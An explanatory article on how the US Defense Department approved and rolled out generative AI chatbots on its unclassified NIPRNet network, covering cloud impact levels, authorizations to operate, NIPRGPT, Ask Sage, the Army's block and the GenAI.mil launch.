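# NIPRNet and the rollout of generative AI tools on the Pentagon's unclassified network

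## The unclassified network and how an AI tool gets approved for it

NIPRNet, the Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network, is the computer network the US Department of Defense (DoD) uses for unclassified work, including sensitive work. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which supplies the department's shared networks, runs it. Since June 2024, people on the network have had access to a succession of approved AI chatbots. The Air Force Research Laboratory ran one, NIPRGPT, until December 2025. Another, Ask Sage, is a commercial platform. GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025, serves the whole department. Since 2025 the department has also used the name Department of War, and some of its documents use only that name.

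### The network and its Secret counterpart

NIPRNet carries e-mail, web services and file transfers. DISA's *SBU IP*, a service description archived in 2016, lists users including the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military departments, senior leaders and the combatant commands, which direct US forces in a region or for a function such as transport. "SBU" stands for "sensitive but unclassified", which roughly describes the information the network is meant to handle. An ordinary office computer on a US base is usually connected to NIPRNet.

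People on NIPRNet reach the public internet through shared gateways instead of separate connections for each office. The department can inspect traffic and block websites at those gateways.

Secret material travels on a different network, SIPRNet (Secret Internet Protocol Router Network). It uses the same internet technology as NIPRNet but has its own connections, and its users cannot browse the public web from it. Top Secret material has its own network too. A person with the required clearance may hold accounts on both NIPRNet and SIPRNet. The Department of the Army's *Army System Authorization and Access Request Policy* (2025), for example, limits users to systems at or below the classification level named in their authorization.

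DISA does not control every part of these networks. According to a Department of the Air Force manual, the services must obtain and pay for shared network services through DISA, but the Air Force manages its own segment. DISA's control is still growing. In June 2026, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the combatant commands to hand over their common-use unclassified and Secret networks to the agency (Bennet, 2026, *DOW CIO Kirsten Davies Mandates Combatant Command IT Asset Transition to DISA*).

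### What it means for a chatbot to be "on NIPRNet"

These chatbots use large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An LLM answers a prompt by generating one piece of text at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. Large models need racks of specialized processors, so they do not run on the user's machine. When officials say a chatbot is "on NIPRNet", they usually mean that it runs in an authorized government or commercial cloud and that people can open it from a NIPRNet computer.

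The user logs in through a browser with a common access card (CAC), the smart card that DoD staff and contractors carry. The card holds digital certificates that identify its owner. A request involving sensitive data then passes through a department-approved network boundary and over a private connection to the cloud provider.

Many of these tools also offer retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For example, when a user uploads a 300-page travel regulation, the software splits it into passages and indexes them. If the user then asks whether the regulation covers a rental car, the software finds the passages closest to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the LLM writes an answer from the combined text. RAG does not change the model, but it puts more official material in the cloud because users upload whole files as well as typing prompts.

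This is also why public chatbots worried security officials. An employee with a deadline can paste a contract file into one in a few seconds. The text is then on servers that no DoD official has approved for it, and the company may, depending on its terms, keep it or use it to train later models. An approved tool gives that employee an alternative. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) limits staff to generative AI tools with an authorization that matches the sensitivity of the data. It gives no figure for how often people had used tools without that authorization.

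### Impact levels

A cloud service's impact level determines which data it may hold. DISA defines the levels in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)*, Version 1, Release 2, dated 30 January 2025. Each level reflects how sensitive the information is and how much harm would follow if someone stole it, altered it or made it unavailable. The levels are numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6 because DISA once had six levels and dropped 1 and 3, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.

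The middle of the scale concerns controlled unclassified information (CUI). This is unclassified information that the government creates or possesses and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. Contract bids and some technical data are common examples.

| Impact level | Data it admits | Starting point for the security assessment | How NIPRNet or SIPRNet users connect |
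|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information, and non-public information of low sensitivity that is not CUI | FedRAMP Moderate | Public internet |
| 4 | CUI and other mission data | FedRAMP Moderate or High, plus DoD requirements | Approved NIPRNet boundary and private connection |
| 5 | CUI that needs stronger protection, and data from unclassified national security systems | FedRAMP High, plus DoD requirements | Approved NIPRNet boundary and private connection |
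| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | FedRAMP High, plus DoD requirements and controls for classified data | SIPRNet or another approved private circuit |

FedRAMP is the government-wide program for checking the security of cloud services, and its baselines are standard sets of security measures. On 4 May 2026, after DISA wrote the guide, FedRAMP (2026) replaced its own impact levels with classes. Moderate is now Class C and High is Class D, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). DoD's numbered levels are a separate scheme, so a FedRAMP certificate does not by itself give a service Impact Level 5.

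The choice between levels 4 and 5 is partly a matter of judgment. DISA describes the harm from disclosure at both levels as a "serious adverse effect". CUI moves up to level 5 when its owner, a law or another regulation requires more protection, and the official responsible for categorizing the information decides whether that is the case. Unclassified data in national security systems, which include those for intelligence or the command of forces, must always go to level 5 or higher. The two levels also differ in who may share the cloud. A level 4 service can have state governments and contractors among its customers, and in some cases other businesses, while DISA reserves level 5 for federal and DoD communities and the contractors who run systems for them.

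Level 5 is therefore the most important level for a general-purpose chatbot on NIPRNet. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, describes it as the highest authorization for sensitive, nonpublic unclassified data. The models on GenAI.mil have this authorization.

A made-up case shows how the levels work. A company offers the department a drafting assistant authorized at Impact Level 5, and an officer wants it to summarize three documents.

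- A press release that is already on a public website needs only Impact Level 2. The assistant can take it, because DISA automatically grants the lower levels to a service that has passed at a higher one.
- A contract file marked as CUI, with the bidders' prices in it, needs at least Impact Level 4, or 5 if its owner has decided that it warrants more protection. The assistant can take it in either case.
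- A Secret plan needs Impact Level 6 and a tool that the officer reaches from SIPRNet. The assistant cannot take it. Retyping the plan in other words would not help, since the classification belongs to the information and not to the file.

NIPRGPT was an Impact Level 5 system, but the Department of the Air Force still barred users from entering personally identifiable information, protected health information or export-controlled data. A contract file containing employees' home addresses would have been off limits regardless of its impact level. The department also warned of "classification by compilation", in which several documents that are harmless alone can add up to something classified when a user gathers them in one place. RAG makes it very easy to gather documents in this way.

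### From security controls to an authority to operate

The department makes two decisions about each commercial cloud service. DISA decides whether the service is secure enough to hold DoD information at a given level. An official in the organization that wants to use the service then decides whether to accept the risk for its own data and purpose.

The company with the drafting assistant would first need a sponsor, because at Impact Levels 4 and above a DoD component (a military branch, agency or command) must put the service forward. The company then has to meet a long list of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue. The controls cover things like who can log in, how the service encrypts data and what it records in its logs. DoD adds its own controls to the FedRAMP baseline, and more for particular kinds of data.

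An accredited outside firm tests the service against the list. DISA calls this firm a "third-party assessment organization" in its guide, while FedRAMP has used the term "independent assessor" since 2026. DISA's security staff check the firm's report and write an overall assessment of the risk, and DISA's authorizing official then approves or refuses a provisional authorization. If the service already has a FedRAMP authorization, DISA reuses the evidence from it and looks mainly at DoD's additional requirements.

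A provisional authorization covers one service, not everything its maker sells. If the drafting assistant runs inside another company's approved cloud, it inherits that cloud's security, but DISA still requires an assessment of the assistant itself. If the underlying cloud loses its authorization, the assistant may lose its own. The assessment does not determine whether the service is ready to connect to NIPRNet, which other policies govern.

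An authorizing official at the customer organization, such as the Air Force, then reviews the provisional authorization and how the Air Force plans to set up and use the assistant. If the official accepts the remaining risk, he or she grants an authority to operate (ATO), and Air Force staff can start using the assistant.

Tools that the government builds for itself can take a shorter path. If a DoD component owns the infrastructure, its own authorizing official can grant the ATO after an assessment. NIPRGPT was an Air Force system with an ATO. The Department of the Air Force reported that the system had undergone independent security assessments and that a certified DoD "red team", testers who act as an adversary, had extensively attacked both the infrastructure and the models.

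Monitoring continues after a tool is approved. For NIPRGPT, a DISA unit watched for threats and responded to incidents, and automated sensors tracked logs and known weaknesses. The monitoring also covered users. An approved chatbot keeps official data away from outsiders, but NIPRGPT users had to accept at login that the government could inspect and seize anything they stored on the system.

In September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced that the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct would replace the Risk Management Framework, the process behind these steps. It faulted the old framework for static checklists and manual work that slowed delivery. The new construct puts more weight on automated monitoring throughout a system's life and on "reciprocity", in which one organization reuses another's assessment.

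Reciprocity, in which one component accepts another's authorization, has been a weak point. An ATO from an official in one component permits use only within that component. If the Air Force authorizes the drafting assistant, an Army official still has to decide whether the Army can use it. That official might hold more sensitive data, distrust one of the controls, or see no reason to risk a second tool when the Army already pays for a similar one. The Army was later able to block NIPRGPT because it makes its own authorization decisions, and such a refusal is not in itself evidence that the tool is insecure. DISA gives a related warning about authorizations from civilian agencies, which may have accepted risks that DoD should not.

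When the Defense Department's chief information officer and DISA designate a cloud service as an enterprise service, it can receive an enterprise ATO that any component may rely on. This suits a department-wide chatbot much better than a series of separate approvals.

### What authorization does not test

All of this is about protecting data and systems. Security assessors ask about confidentiality, integrity and availability. Integrity here means that nobody has improperly altered the information, not that the information is true.

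An LLM can produce a fluent false statement, called a "hallucination", even on a secure system. The drafting assistant could give the wrong deadline for the officer's contract without a security failure, and its Impact Level 5 authorization would still be valid. RAG makes such errors less likely by giving the model the relevant text, but the search may pick the wrong passage, or the model may misstate the right one.

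An ATO allows an officer to put a contract file into the assistant, but the officer still has to read the contract to check that the summary is right. The Department of the Air Force told NIPRGPT's users that the tool was an aid, not an authority, and that they were responsible for checking its answers.

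## NIPRGPT, Ask Sage and the Army's block, 2023 to 2025

On 10 August 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks created Task Force Lima to study generative AI for the whole department. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) led it. In her memo, *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Department of Defense, 2023), Hicks asked the task force to speed up promising projects and work out how to guard against their risks.

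Seven weeks later, the Space Force, which is part of the Department of the Air Force, imposed its own restrictions. In a memo dated 29 September 2023, its chief technology and innovation officer, Lisa Costa, barred staff from using generative AI tools on government computers until her office approved them. According to KSL's *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT*, she cited "data aggregation risks", presumably the same worry that the Air Force later described as classification by compilation. But Costa also wrote that the technology would revolutionize the workforce, and a spokesperson called the ban a temporary pause and said guidance might follow within 30 days.

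One objector, Nicolas Chaillan, had a product at stake. He had resigned as the Air Force's first chief software officer in 2021 and later founded Ask Sage, which sells a generative AI platform to government. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban*) that about 500 Guardians (members of the Space Force) had used Ask Sage over six months without a security incident. He argued that a ban would push people to use such tools on their own devices, which he considered riskier. He also asked whether the Pentagon was planning to build its own chatbot at great expense to taxpayers. No official had publicly discussed such a plan, but the Air Force had a chatbot running within nine months.

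### NIPRGPT

The Air Force Research Laboratory and the Air Force's chief information officer launched NIPRGPT in June 2024. It was part of Dark Saber, a platform that airmen and Guardians use to build new software for the force. The laboratory's Information Directorate in Rome, New York, had developed the platform. Anyone in the Department of the Air Force with a common access card, including contractors, could register, and NIPRGPT was free for users and their units. Users could ask it questions, have it draft letters, background papers and code, and upload documents to a workspace that stayed private unless they shared it.

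In its launch announcement, the Air Force Research Laboratory described NIPRGPT as an "experimental bridge". Alexis Bonnell, the laboratory's chief information officer, said that larger commercial tools were still going through the department's security requirements, and that staff could build skills with NIPRGPT in the meantime. The Air Force also wanted data, such as how much computing power the tool used, and feedback to help it write policy and negotiate with vendors.

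Five months later, the laboratory's AI lead, Amanda Bullock, was still playing down the tool. In DefenseScoop's *How things are going with the Air Force's experimental NIPRGPT chatbot*, she called it a research experiment and said she hoped commercial tools would "vastly surpass" it. People mostly used it to summarize and draft documents and to write code, and both pilots and engineers used it for coding. Some enthusiasts asked for their own copy of NIPRGPT, and her team pointed them to companies that already sold what they needed. Bullock's main complaint was a shortage of computing power, both in the military's own high-performance computing centers and at its commercial vendors.

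The Air Force never disclosed which models NIPRGPT used, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how the chatbot compared with what the Air Force could have bought. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, the models were customized versions of publicly available ones and reportedly included Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

The most detailed public account of NIPRGPT in use comes from Space Systems Command, which buys satellites and launches for the Space Force. In late 2024 a team there was setting up a new program and had to break its strategic plan down into many "tickets", the individual work items in a planning tool called Jira. During the lull after Thanksgiving, the team gave NIPRGPT the plan and a carefully written prompt, and it produced tickets with descriptions, acceptance criteria and a definition of when each one was done.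 Over the next two weeks the experiment spread to other tasks. According to Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), work that had taken two or three people a full week now took one person an hour or two.

Taken literally, that is at least a fortyfold saving in labor, but the figures are one team's recollection, not the result of a timed trial. NIPRGPT also wrote code to automate ticket creation, but the code often did not match what Jira's import function expected. Somebody had to fix it by hand, often in a basic text editor, and Defense Acquisition Magazine reports that this sometimes used up all the time the model had saved. Many colleagues did not know that NIPRGPT existed or how to get into it, and this limited wider use at the command more than skepticism did.

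More than 80,000 airmen and Guardians tried NIPRGPT in its first three months. Members of the other services could use it too. By December 2025, when the Air Force was about to close it, the total had passed 700,000 people across the department, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. That is a little under a quarter of the Pentagon's workforce of over three million, counting contractors. Both figures include people who opened the tool only once, so they don't show how many came back.

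### Ask Sage and the Army's own tools

Ask Sage offers customers models from several companies, along with open-source ones, on a single platform. The laboratory that made NIPRGPT also had dealings with Ask Sage. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test* describes a December 2023 procurement record titled "Ask Sage: Generative AI Acquisition Accelerator". When 404 Media requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, the laboratory blacked out many pages and would not explain the purpose of the research.

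The Army became Ask Sage's most important military customer. In guidance issued in June 2024, the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, asked for careful evaluation of the privacy and security of large language models. In September, the Army installed Ask Sage in cArmy, its cloud environment, using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service. The Army started with 400 accounts, according to DefenseScoop's *Army implements generative AI platform to cArmy cloud environment*, and Ask Sage expected to expand to the whole Army.

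In October 2024 DISA granted Ask Sage a provisional authorization at Impact Level 5. Ask Sage said it was the first generative AI platform to receive one, and advertised prices from $15 a month. The company also claimed 30,000 users in the department, up from the 10,000 Chaillan had claimed a year earlier. A Pentagon spokesperson had not been able to verify the earlier number.

The larger rollout came in May 2025 with the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, which is Ask Sage's software running in the Army's cloud. Users got 30 days free, then needed tokens, which are prepaid credits. The Army's chief information officer had bought a limited supply, and once those ran out a unit had to buy its own. According to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025), the contract lets the Army order up to $49 million in total over five years. Actual orders may come to much less.

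Under this arrangement, a soldier whose trial had run out needed a superior who thought the tool was worth paying for, whereas an airman could use NIPRGPT indefinitely without asking anyone for money. Charging for use may discourage experimentation, but it also gives commanders a reason to ask whether the tool is useful.

The Army's favorite example of a benefit was a clerical one. Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer of the Army's Enterprise Cloud Management Agency, said that the Workspace had helped to update 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week. At ten minutes each, a person would have needed 50,000 hours. The Army converted this to 5.7 years, which is right only for someone who never sleeps. At 2,000 working hours a year it comes to 25 years. The Army did not say how many of the new descriptions anyone had checked, or how many were wrong, and checking them all would eat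 into the saving. (The Workspace also drafted the announcement in which these figures appeared.)

In June 2025 the CDAO joined the Army in a $10 million first-year agreement with Ask Sage, which gave the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense unlimited access through the Army's Workspace (Ask Sage, 2025). Ask Sage also made productivity claims in its press release, including that customers work up to 35 times faster, but didn't explain how this was measured.

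BigBear.ai, a publicly traded defense technology company, now owns Ask Sage. It announced the deal in November 2025 and has since completed it for $250 million in cash, according to *BigBear.ai Finalizes $250M Acquisition of Ask Sage*. BigBear.ai said Ask Sage had more than 100,000 users. Less than a month after the announcement, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which offers a similar service to the whole department.

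The Army did not drop Ask Sage as a result. In January 2026 an Army spokesperson said that the Workspace was still available, with more than 23 models (DefenseScoop, *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out*, 2026). The other services have mostly moved to GenAI.mil. Hunterbrook Media's *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?* suggests that Ask Sage may keep some classified work, because Ask Sage claims authorizations for Secret and Top Secret data that GenAI.mil lacked at launch. Hunterbrook's affiliated fund had bet against BigBear.ai's shares, so Hunterbrook had no obvious reason to favor the company.

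The Army also had its own chatbot, CamoGPT, which its AI Integration Center began prototyping in 2024. Thousands of people reportedly used it each day to draw on Army doctrine and training materials. The small team hosted open-source models from Meta, Google and Mistral, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence*, and did not train its own. It hoped to develop an Army-specific model that would be better with acronyms and doctrine. Once the Workspace was available, the Army turned CamoGPT back into a research project, which it now uses to test AI agents, among other things.

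### The Army blocks NIPRGPT

The Army blocked NIPRGPT on its networks in April 2025. Waterman (2025) reported the block on 25 June in *Army Blocks Air Force's AI Program Over Data Security Concerns* and wrote that the Army's reasons were cybersecurity and data governance.

The Army's block came at least two weeks before the Workspace went online in May. Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* places the block after the launch, but Garciga dated the decision to April in an interview for the same article, as did later press reports. Between the block and the launch, the Army still had Ask Sage, which had been in its cloud since the previous September.

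Garciga told Breaking Defense that NIPRGPT was one of several "first wave" government tools that the Army had blocked. He praised them for giving people practice, but said the Army was not comfortable with their security, especially for handling personally identifiable information and, in a couple of instances, sensitive contract data. He was also concerned about record-keeping, because the Army has to preserve official records and answer Freedom of Information Act requests whether or not somebody used AI to do the work. He thought commercial products had become better at this.

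Chiulli emphasized security less. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*, he described the block as part of a move from experimenting with AI to using it "for real", which required a governance framework. By that reasoning, NIPRGPT's status as an experiment could have been enough reason to block it.

The Department of the Air Force gave its account of NIPRGPT's security in a cybersecurity FAQ that it cleared for release on 8 July 2025, less than two weeks after Waterman's report. The FAQ did not mention the Army. The department stated that NIPRGPT met the control standards for national security systems, which are stricter than those for ordinary office software, and that it was authorized for operational work. It said that every interaction was logged and audited, and that encryption kept users' sessions apart. The department also cited NIPRGPT's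 Impact Level 5 status, red-team attacks and DISA monitoring.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Garciga's main example was personal information, which the Air Force's rules barred from NIPRGPT along with anything else the Privacy Act protects. An Army personnel office could not have used NIPRGPT to work through soldiers' files without breaking those rules. The Air Force could reasonably consider the system secure for the data it allowed there, even though the Army wanted a tool that allowed more kinds of data.

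The Air Force listed the forbidden data in warnings and in the terms of use, but its FAQ mentions no filter that would stop a user from pasting in a roster with home addresses. Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force brigadier general who directs cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has said of AI systems in general that nobody can simply remove information once it is in. An Army official might accept all the Air Force's technical assurances and still not want to rely on users to follow the rules.

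Contract data is harder to explain, because it was not on the Air Force's list of forbidden data and the department said that NIPRGPT had protections for controlled unclassified information, the category that usually covers sensitive contract data. On this point the two services seem to have disagreed about whether the protections were good enough. The public cannot judge, because the details of NIPRGPT's architecture and defenses are controlled information. Neither Garciga nor Chiulli pointed to a breach.

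The CDAO had anticipated this kind of problem four months before the block, when it urged the department in its *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) to harmonize policies so that organizations would accept one another's authorizations to operate wherever possible. It also recommended closing the task force and dividing its work among permanent offices.

### Building or buying

Some AI companies complained that the Air Force was wasting time and money by developing its own system when it could have used commercial ones. Chaillan makes the fullest public version of this argument in Nextgov's *AI.gov* (2025), although he was criticizing a chatbot project at the General Services Administration, a civilian agency. He contends that federal purchasing rules require agencies to buy commercial products instead of developing their own, and that in-house tools tend to arrive late, have fewer features,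 and cost more to maintain. He also argues that companies that have spent millions on security authorizations will stop seeking them if the government competes with them, and that employees given a poor official tool will turn to unauthorized ones.

Chaillan was selling a direct competitor to the tools he criticized, so his claims need checking, though that doesn't justify dismissing them. Garciga, who was a buyer, also saw no need for the government to spend money reinventing what industry had already made. He pointed out that banks and drug companies have to control their data too.

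However, the word "build" is misleading here. An Air Force spokesperson described NIPRGPT to DefenseScoop as a set of commercial tools that industry had integrated in coordination with the laboratory. The spokesperson said this in December 2025, when the Air Force was closing the system and had some interest in sounding friendly to industry, but the description fits the reports of customized public models. The laboratory put together the layer around the models, meaning the login, chat window, document search and hosting. Ask Sage sells much the same layer. So the dispute was mainly about who should make and run the software between military users and other companies' models, and who should be paid for it.

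On timing, the Air Force has a good case for opening NIPRGPT in June 2024. If Ask Sage was right that it held the first Impact Level 5 authorization for a generative AI platform, no commercial rival had one until October. The case for keeping NIPRGPT running for another 14 months is weaker, because Ask Sage says it was by then authorized for use in the Air Force and Space Force as well as the Army.

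In December 2024, the CDAO recommended that the department use commercial products wherever they were good enough and reserve its own research for military needs that those products could not meet. But it also wanted to expand NIPRGPT and CamoGPT faster, so that people would have something safer than public chatbots to paste their work into. This argument uses Chaillan's point about unauthorized tools to support the official ones. It has some support, since hundreds of thousands of people at least tried NIPRGPT.

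Whether NIPRGPT was wasteful depends on what it cost, and the laboratory's launch announcement gave no figure. "No additional cost" to units meant only that another part of the government was paying. Commercial subscriptions at $15 a month for the first 80,000 users would have cost $14.4 million a year, though a bulk contract would probably have been cheaper per person and many of those users would never have needed a subscription. If the Air Force ran NIPRGPT for much less than that, the critics were wrong about the cost, at least for the early months.

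## The launch of GenAI.mil and the closure of NIPRGPT

In the summer of 2025, the CDAO began to act on its own advice to buy commercial AI. On 14 July it awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, four American companies that make some of the most advanced models. Each contract allowed spending of up to $200 million but did not guarantee that amount. The CDAO (2025) wanted the companies' help in developing AI agents, models set up to carry out multi-step tasks without a prompt at each step. It did not mention a chatbot for the whole department, and for general use it was still relying on Ask Sage, among other platforms.

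Less than five months later, on 9 December, Emil Michael announced GenAI.mil, a chatbot for everyone in the department. Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, oversees the CDAO. Earlier that month he had told reporters that he would start pushing AI tools to the department's three million users within days or weeks. In GovCIO Media & Research's *GenAI.mil Makes Debut as DOW Pushes Commercial AI at Scale*, he compared the tools to the first touchscreen phones, which people had to see and use before they could adapt. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025), he also said that the department had "very little to show" for the past five years in AI, although by the Air Force's count 700,000 people had tried NIPRGPT in that period.

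### What opened on 9 December

GenAI.mil began with one product, Gemini for Government, which combines Google's Gemini models with search and document tools. In *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, Lopez later wrote that the original site hosted a link to the department's version of Gemini. The department supplied the portal, and Google ran the product in its commercial cloud, which has an Impact Level 5 authorization, according to Google Cloud (2025).

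On the government's side, the War Department (2025) credited the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a team in Michael's office. Lane, in *Hanscom-based Cyber and Networks division key to AI innovation*, writes that the CDAO led the project and that an Air Force team at Hanscom Air Force Base helped get the service online.

For GenAI.mil, the department also bought most of the software around the models, whereas NIPRGPT's developers had put together their own. The companies that had complained about government-run chatbots had largely got what they wanted, although Google, not Ask Sage, made the first sale.

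*Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) explains that staff reach the site from a computer on the unclassified network and log in with a common access card. A green banner at the top of the page reminds them what they may share. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), an order signed on 21 January, lists the early features. Users could chat, upload PDF, Word and plain-text files, get answers drawn from those files through RAG, and return to old conversations. They could also use web search and "deep research", in which a model typically runs many searches and writes a longer report on what it finds. The Marine Corps expected the platform to reach classified networks and connect to Marine Corps data later, but gave no dates.

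Google suggested mostly clerical uses for the tools, such as summarizing policy handbooks and extracting key terms from statements of work. It also suggested using them for detailed risk assessments in operational planning, where a mistake could be much more serious.

GenAI.mil accepted controlled unclassified information, but the Marine Corps and the Navy barred users from entering personally identifiable information or protected health information. The Marine Corps also barred anything classified. NIPRGPT had very similar limits, so GenAI.mil was no improvement for an Army personnel office.

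Google promised never to use the department's data on the platform to train its public models, so a contract officer's prompt could not help train the version of Gemini that everyone else uses. The War Department's launch statement did not address training on its data. Google did not say whether it could use the data to improve a model built only for government, and its promise does not cover how long anyone keeps the prompts or who can read them.

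### "I want YOU to use AI"

In a memorandum to the workforce on the day of the launch, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he expected every member of the department to log in, learn the tool and "incorporate it into your workflows immediately". Arroyo (2025), in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*, notes that he also called Gemini the first of several applications. In a video reported in Axios' *U.S. military to use Google Gemini for new AI platform* (2025), Hegseth said staff could use it for research, formatting documents and analyzing video or imagery.

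Many people first learned of GenAI.mil from a pop-up on their screens. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* describes the pop-up as having a logo, a quotation about victory and innovation, a link, and the line "I want YOU to use AI." Cybersecurity training teaches people to distrust such messages. A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that colleagues had wondered whether an adversary had hacked their computers. Lopez, writing for the Pentagon's news service, reported that some employees had suspected a cybersecurity test. Hegseth's e-mail cleared up the confusion, as did posters around the Pentagon of him pointing like Uncle Sam.

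### Web grounding

The feature that drew the most technical criticism was web grounding, in which a model looks up web content before it answers. It works like RAG, except that the passages come from the web and not from files that the user has chosen. Google describes the process for Gemini in general in its developer documentation. Suppose a sergeant asks how much the government will pay for a hotel room in San Antonio:

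1. The software sends the question to Gemini with the search tool switched on.
2. Gemini analyzes the question to determine whether a search could improve the answer. Hotel rates change, so a search probably would.
3. Gemini writes one or more search queries and runs them.
4. It processes the results and combines the relevant information into an answer.
5. The sergeant receives the answer with citations to the web pages behind it.

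Google also sells a version for regulated industries and the public sector, in which the third step uses a stored index that covers only part of what Google Search does. According to Google Cloud's *Web Grounding for Enterprise*, the company updates fast-changing content in the index every six hours and the whole index every 24 hours. The War Department said in its launch statement that GenAI.mil used Google Search, but a defense official described to DefenseScoop an internal dataset of cached web content, which sounds more like the enterprise version.

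The official objected that GenAI.mil had web grounding on by default. Earlier military tools had drawn on documents that users or their units had collected for a purpose, so people knew roughly what sources the model was using. GenAI.mil added web material that nobody in the unit had chosen, which the official called "catastrophic for accuracy in any context". Users could turn web grounding off, but the official doubted that a beginner would know to look for the setting or understand why it mattered.

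Google claims the opposite in its documentation, saying that grounding increases factual accuracy and reduces hallucinations. The War Department went further and said grounding would "ensure outputs are reliable". When DefenseScoop asked about the official's criticism, a Google representative said GenAI.mil used multimodal RAG (retrieval that can handle images and other media as well as text) and linked to a document about how the company curates the index, but did not answer the outlet's specific questions.

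Both sides overstate their case. The sergeant's question has a public answer that changes, and a model without search could easily give last year's rate. If the sergeant asks about the unit's own leave policy, a search may turn up another base's policy, and the model may present it with an authoritative-looking citation. Even with grounding off, the model would still draw on the web, because its training data includes a great deal of web text that the user cannot inspect. The sensible default depends on which kind of question people ask more often. Neither the official nor Google offered DefenseScoop a test on military work that would help settle the issue.

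### Other early reactions

DefenseScoop interviewed people a little over a week after the launch. Most asked for anonymity because they weren't authorized to talk to the press and feared retaliation. The article attributes several of the sharpest criticisms to "a defense official" without making clear whether that was always the same person. The interviews are good evidence of what worried people, but not of how many shared those worries. Michael's office provided no interviews and did not answer detailed questions before publication.

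Several people wanted to know where their prompts went, who could see them, and whether the companies would use them to improve commercial models. Google had already made its promise about training, but these users either had not heard it or did not find it sufficient. Some said that without very clear rules on retention and logging, GenAI.mil could become a new way to expose information by accident. Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran who runs EdgeRunner AI, pointed out that people paste in too much to get a better answer, even on a military site. He was one of the few critics to give his name. He had a commercial interest because his company sells AI systems to the military, but the same concern had led the Air Force to offer NIPRGPT.

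The thin guidance annoyed people as much as the technology did. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit said the tool had "literally been shoved into our face" with no training. Despite Hegseth's memorandum, he did not feel forced to use it, and he decided to wait until somebody explained which tasks it was for. Others asked whether troops should use the tool for a rifle range's risk assessment or a drone flight's weather analysis, and who would be to blame if an uncaught error led to an injury.

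The department said at the launch that it was providing free training to all employees, and Lopez pointed readers to an online training page the next day. So the claim by one of DefenseScoop's sources that there was "no training whatsoever" seems too strong. But the Marine Corps later described the material on that page as "self-help" resources. Employees had to know they needed training and find it themselves, which is a poor way to reach people who have never heard of web grounding.

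One defense official said that people were "furious" because GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT. DefenseScoop does not say which functions they missed. The complaint is plausible at least for the choice of models, since NIPRGPT reportedly included both Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, while GenAI.mil had only Gemini at first. An official familiar with the department's earlier work on LLMs objected to the whole design, calling it a set of "stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into". The worry is that each company's product may keep its own files and history, making it hard for a unit to leave a product it has built its work around. Adding more companies' products would give users more choice but would not necessarily fix this.

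Other users were happier. A senior Army official said that Gemini was one of the better models the military had given them, if not the best, and that it wrote more like a person. An infantry corporal used it to draft standard operating procedures for his company. He gave it an outline and his exact goals, and it suggested points he had not considered. His superiors were pleased, but he warned that everything needed proofreading. A reservist got usable 60-day training plans from it, but they lacked the Army's doctrinal terms and contained some "AI slop".

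The corporal had previously used only commercial models. Other troops told DefenseScoop that they or their peers had used public chatbots for administrative work, and one official feared that this had already caused data spills. The best argument for publicizing the launch so heavily is that anyone who switched from those tools to GenAI.mil was then using a system approved for sensitive unclassified data, and the posters reached people who had never heard of NIPRGPT. Even Collen Roller, NIPRGPT's founder, welcomed the new platform in an e-mail to GovCIO Media & Research and hoped it would make commercial models easier to access.

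### The end of NIPRGPT

The Air Force had planned to retire NIPRGPT in 2026, but its data and AI office told staff in a December memo that the system would close on 31 December 2025, when the current contract ended. Users had about three weeks from the launch of GenAI.mil to move off NIPRGPT.

The office told them to move their work to GenAI.mil or another approved system, but their uploaded files would not transfer automatically, and their chat histories and workspaces would become unavailable. DefenseScoop, which obtained the memo, reported that the Air Force had not provided an export tool. The office still told anyone with critical content that existed only in NIPRGPT to "export or reconstitute it" and store it in an official repository, which probably meant copying and pasting much of it.

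Most users may have lost little. The office reasoned that finished memos and slides should already be in official storage, and people who upload a regulation usually still have a copy. People who had used the tool most fully would have lost more. A team that had spent months refining its prompts and collecting documents for a workspace had to save the prompts by hand and rebuild the workspace elsewhere. The office conceded that GenAI.mil might not meet every need and promised more guidance and stopgaps.

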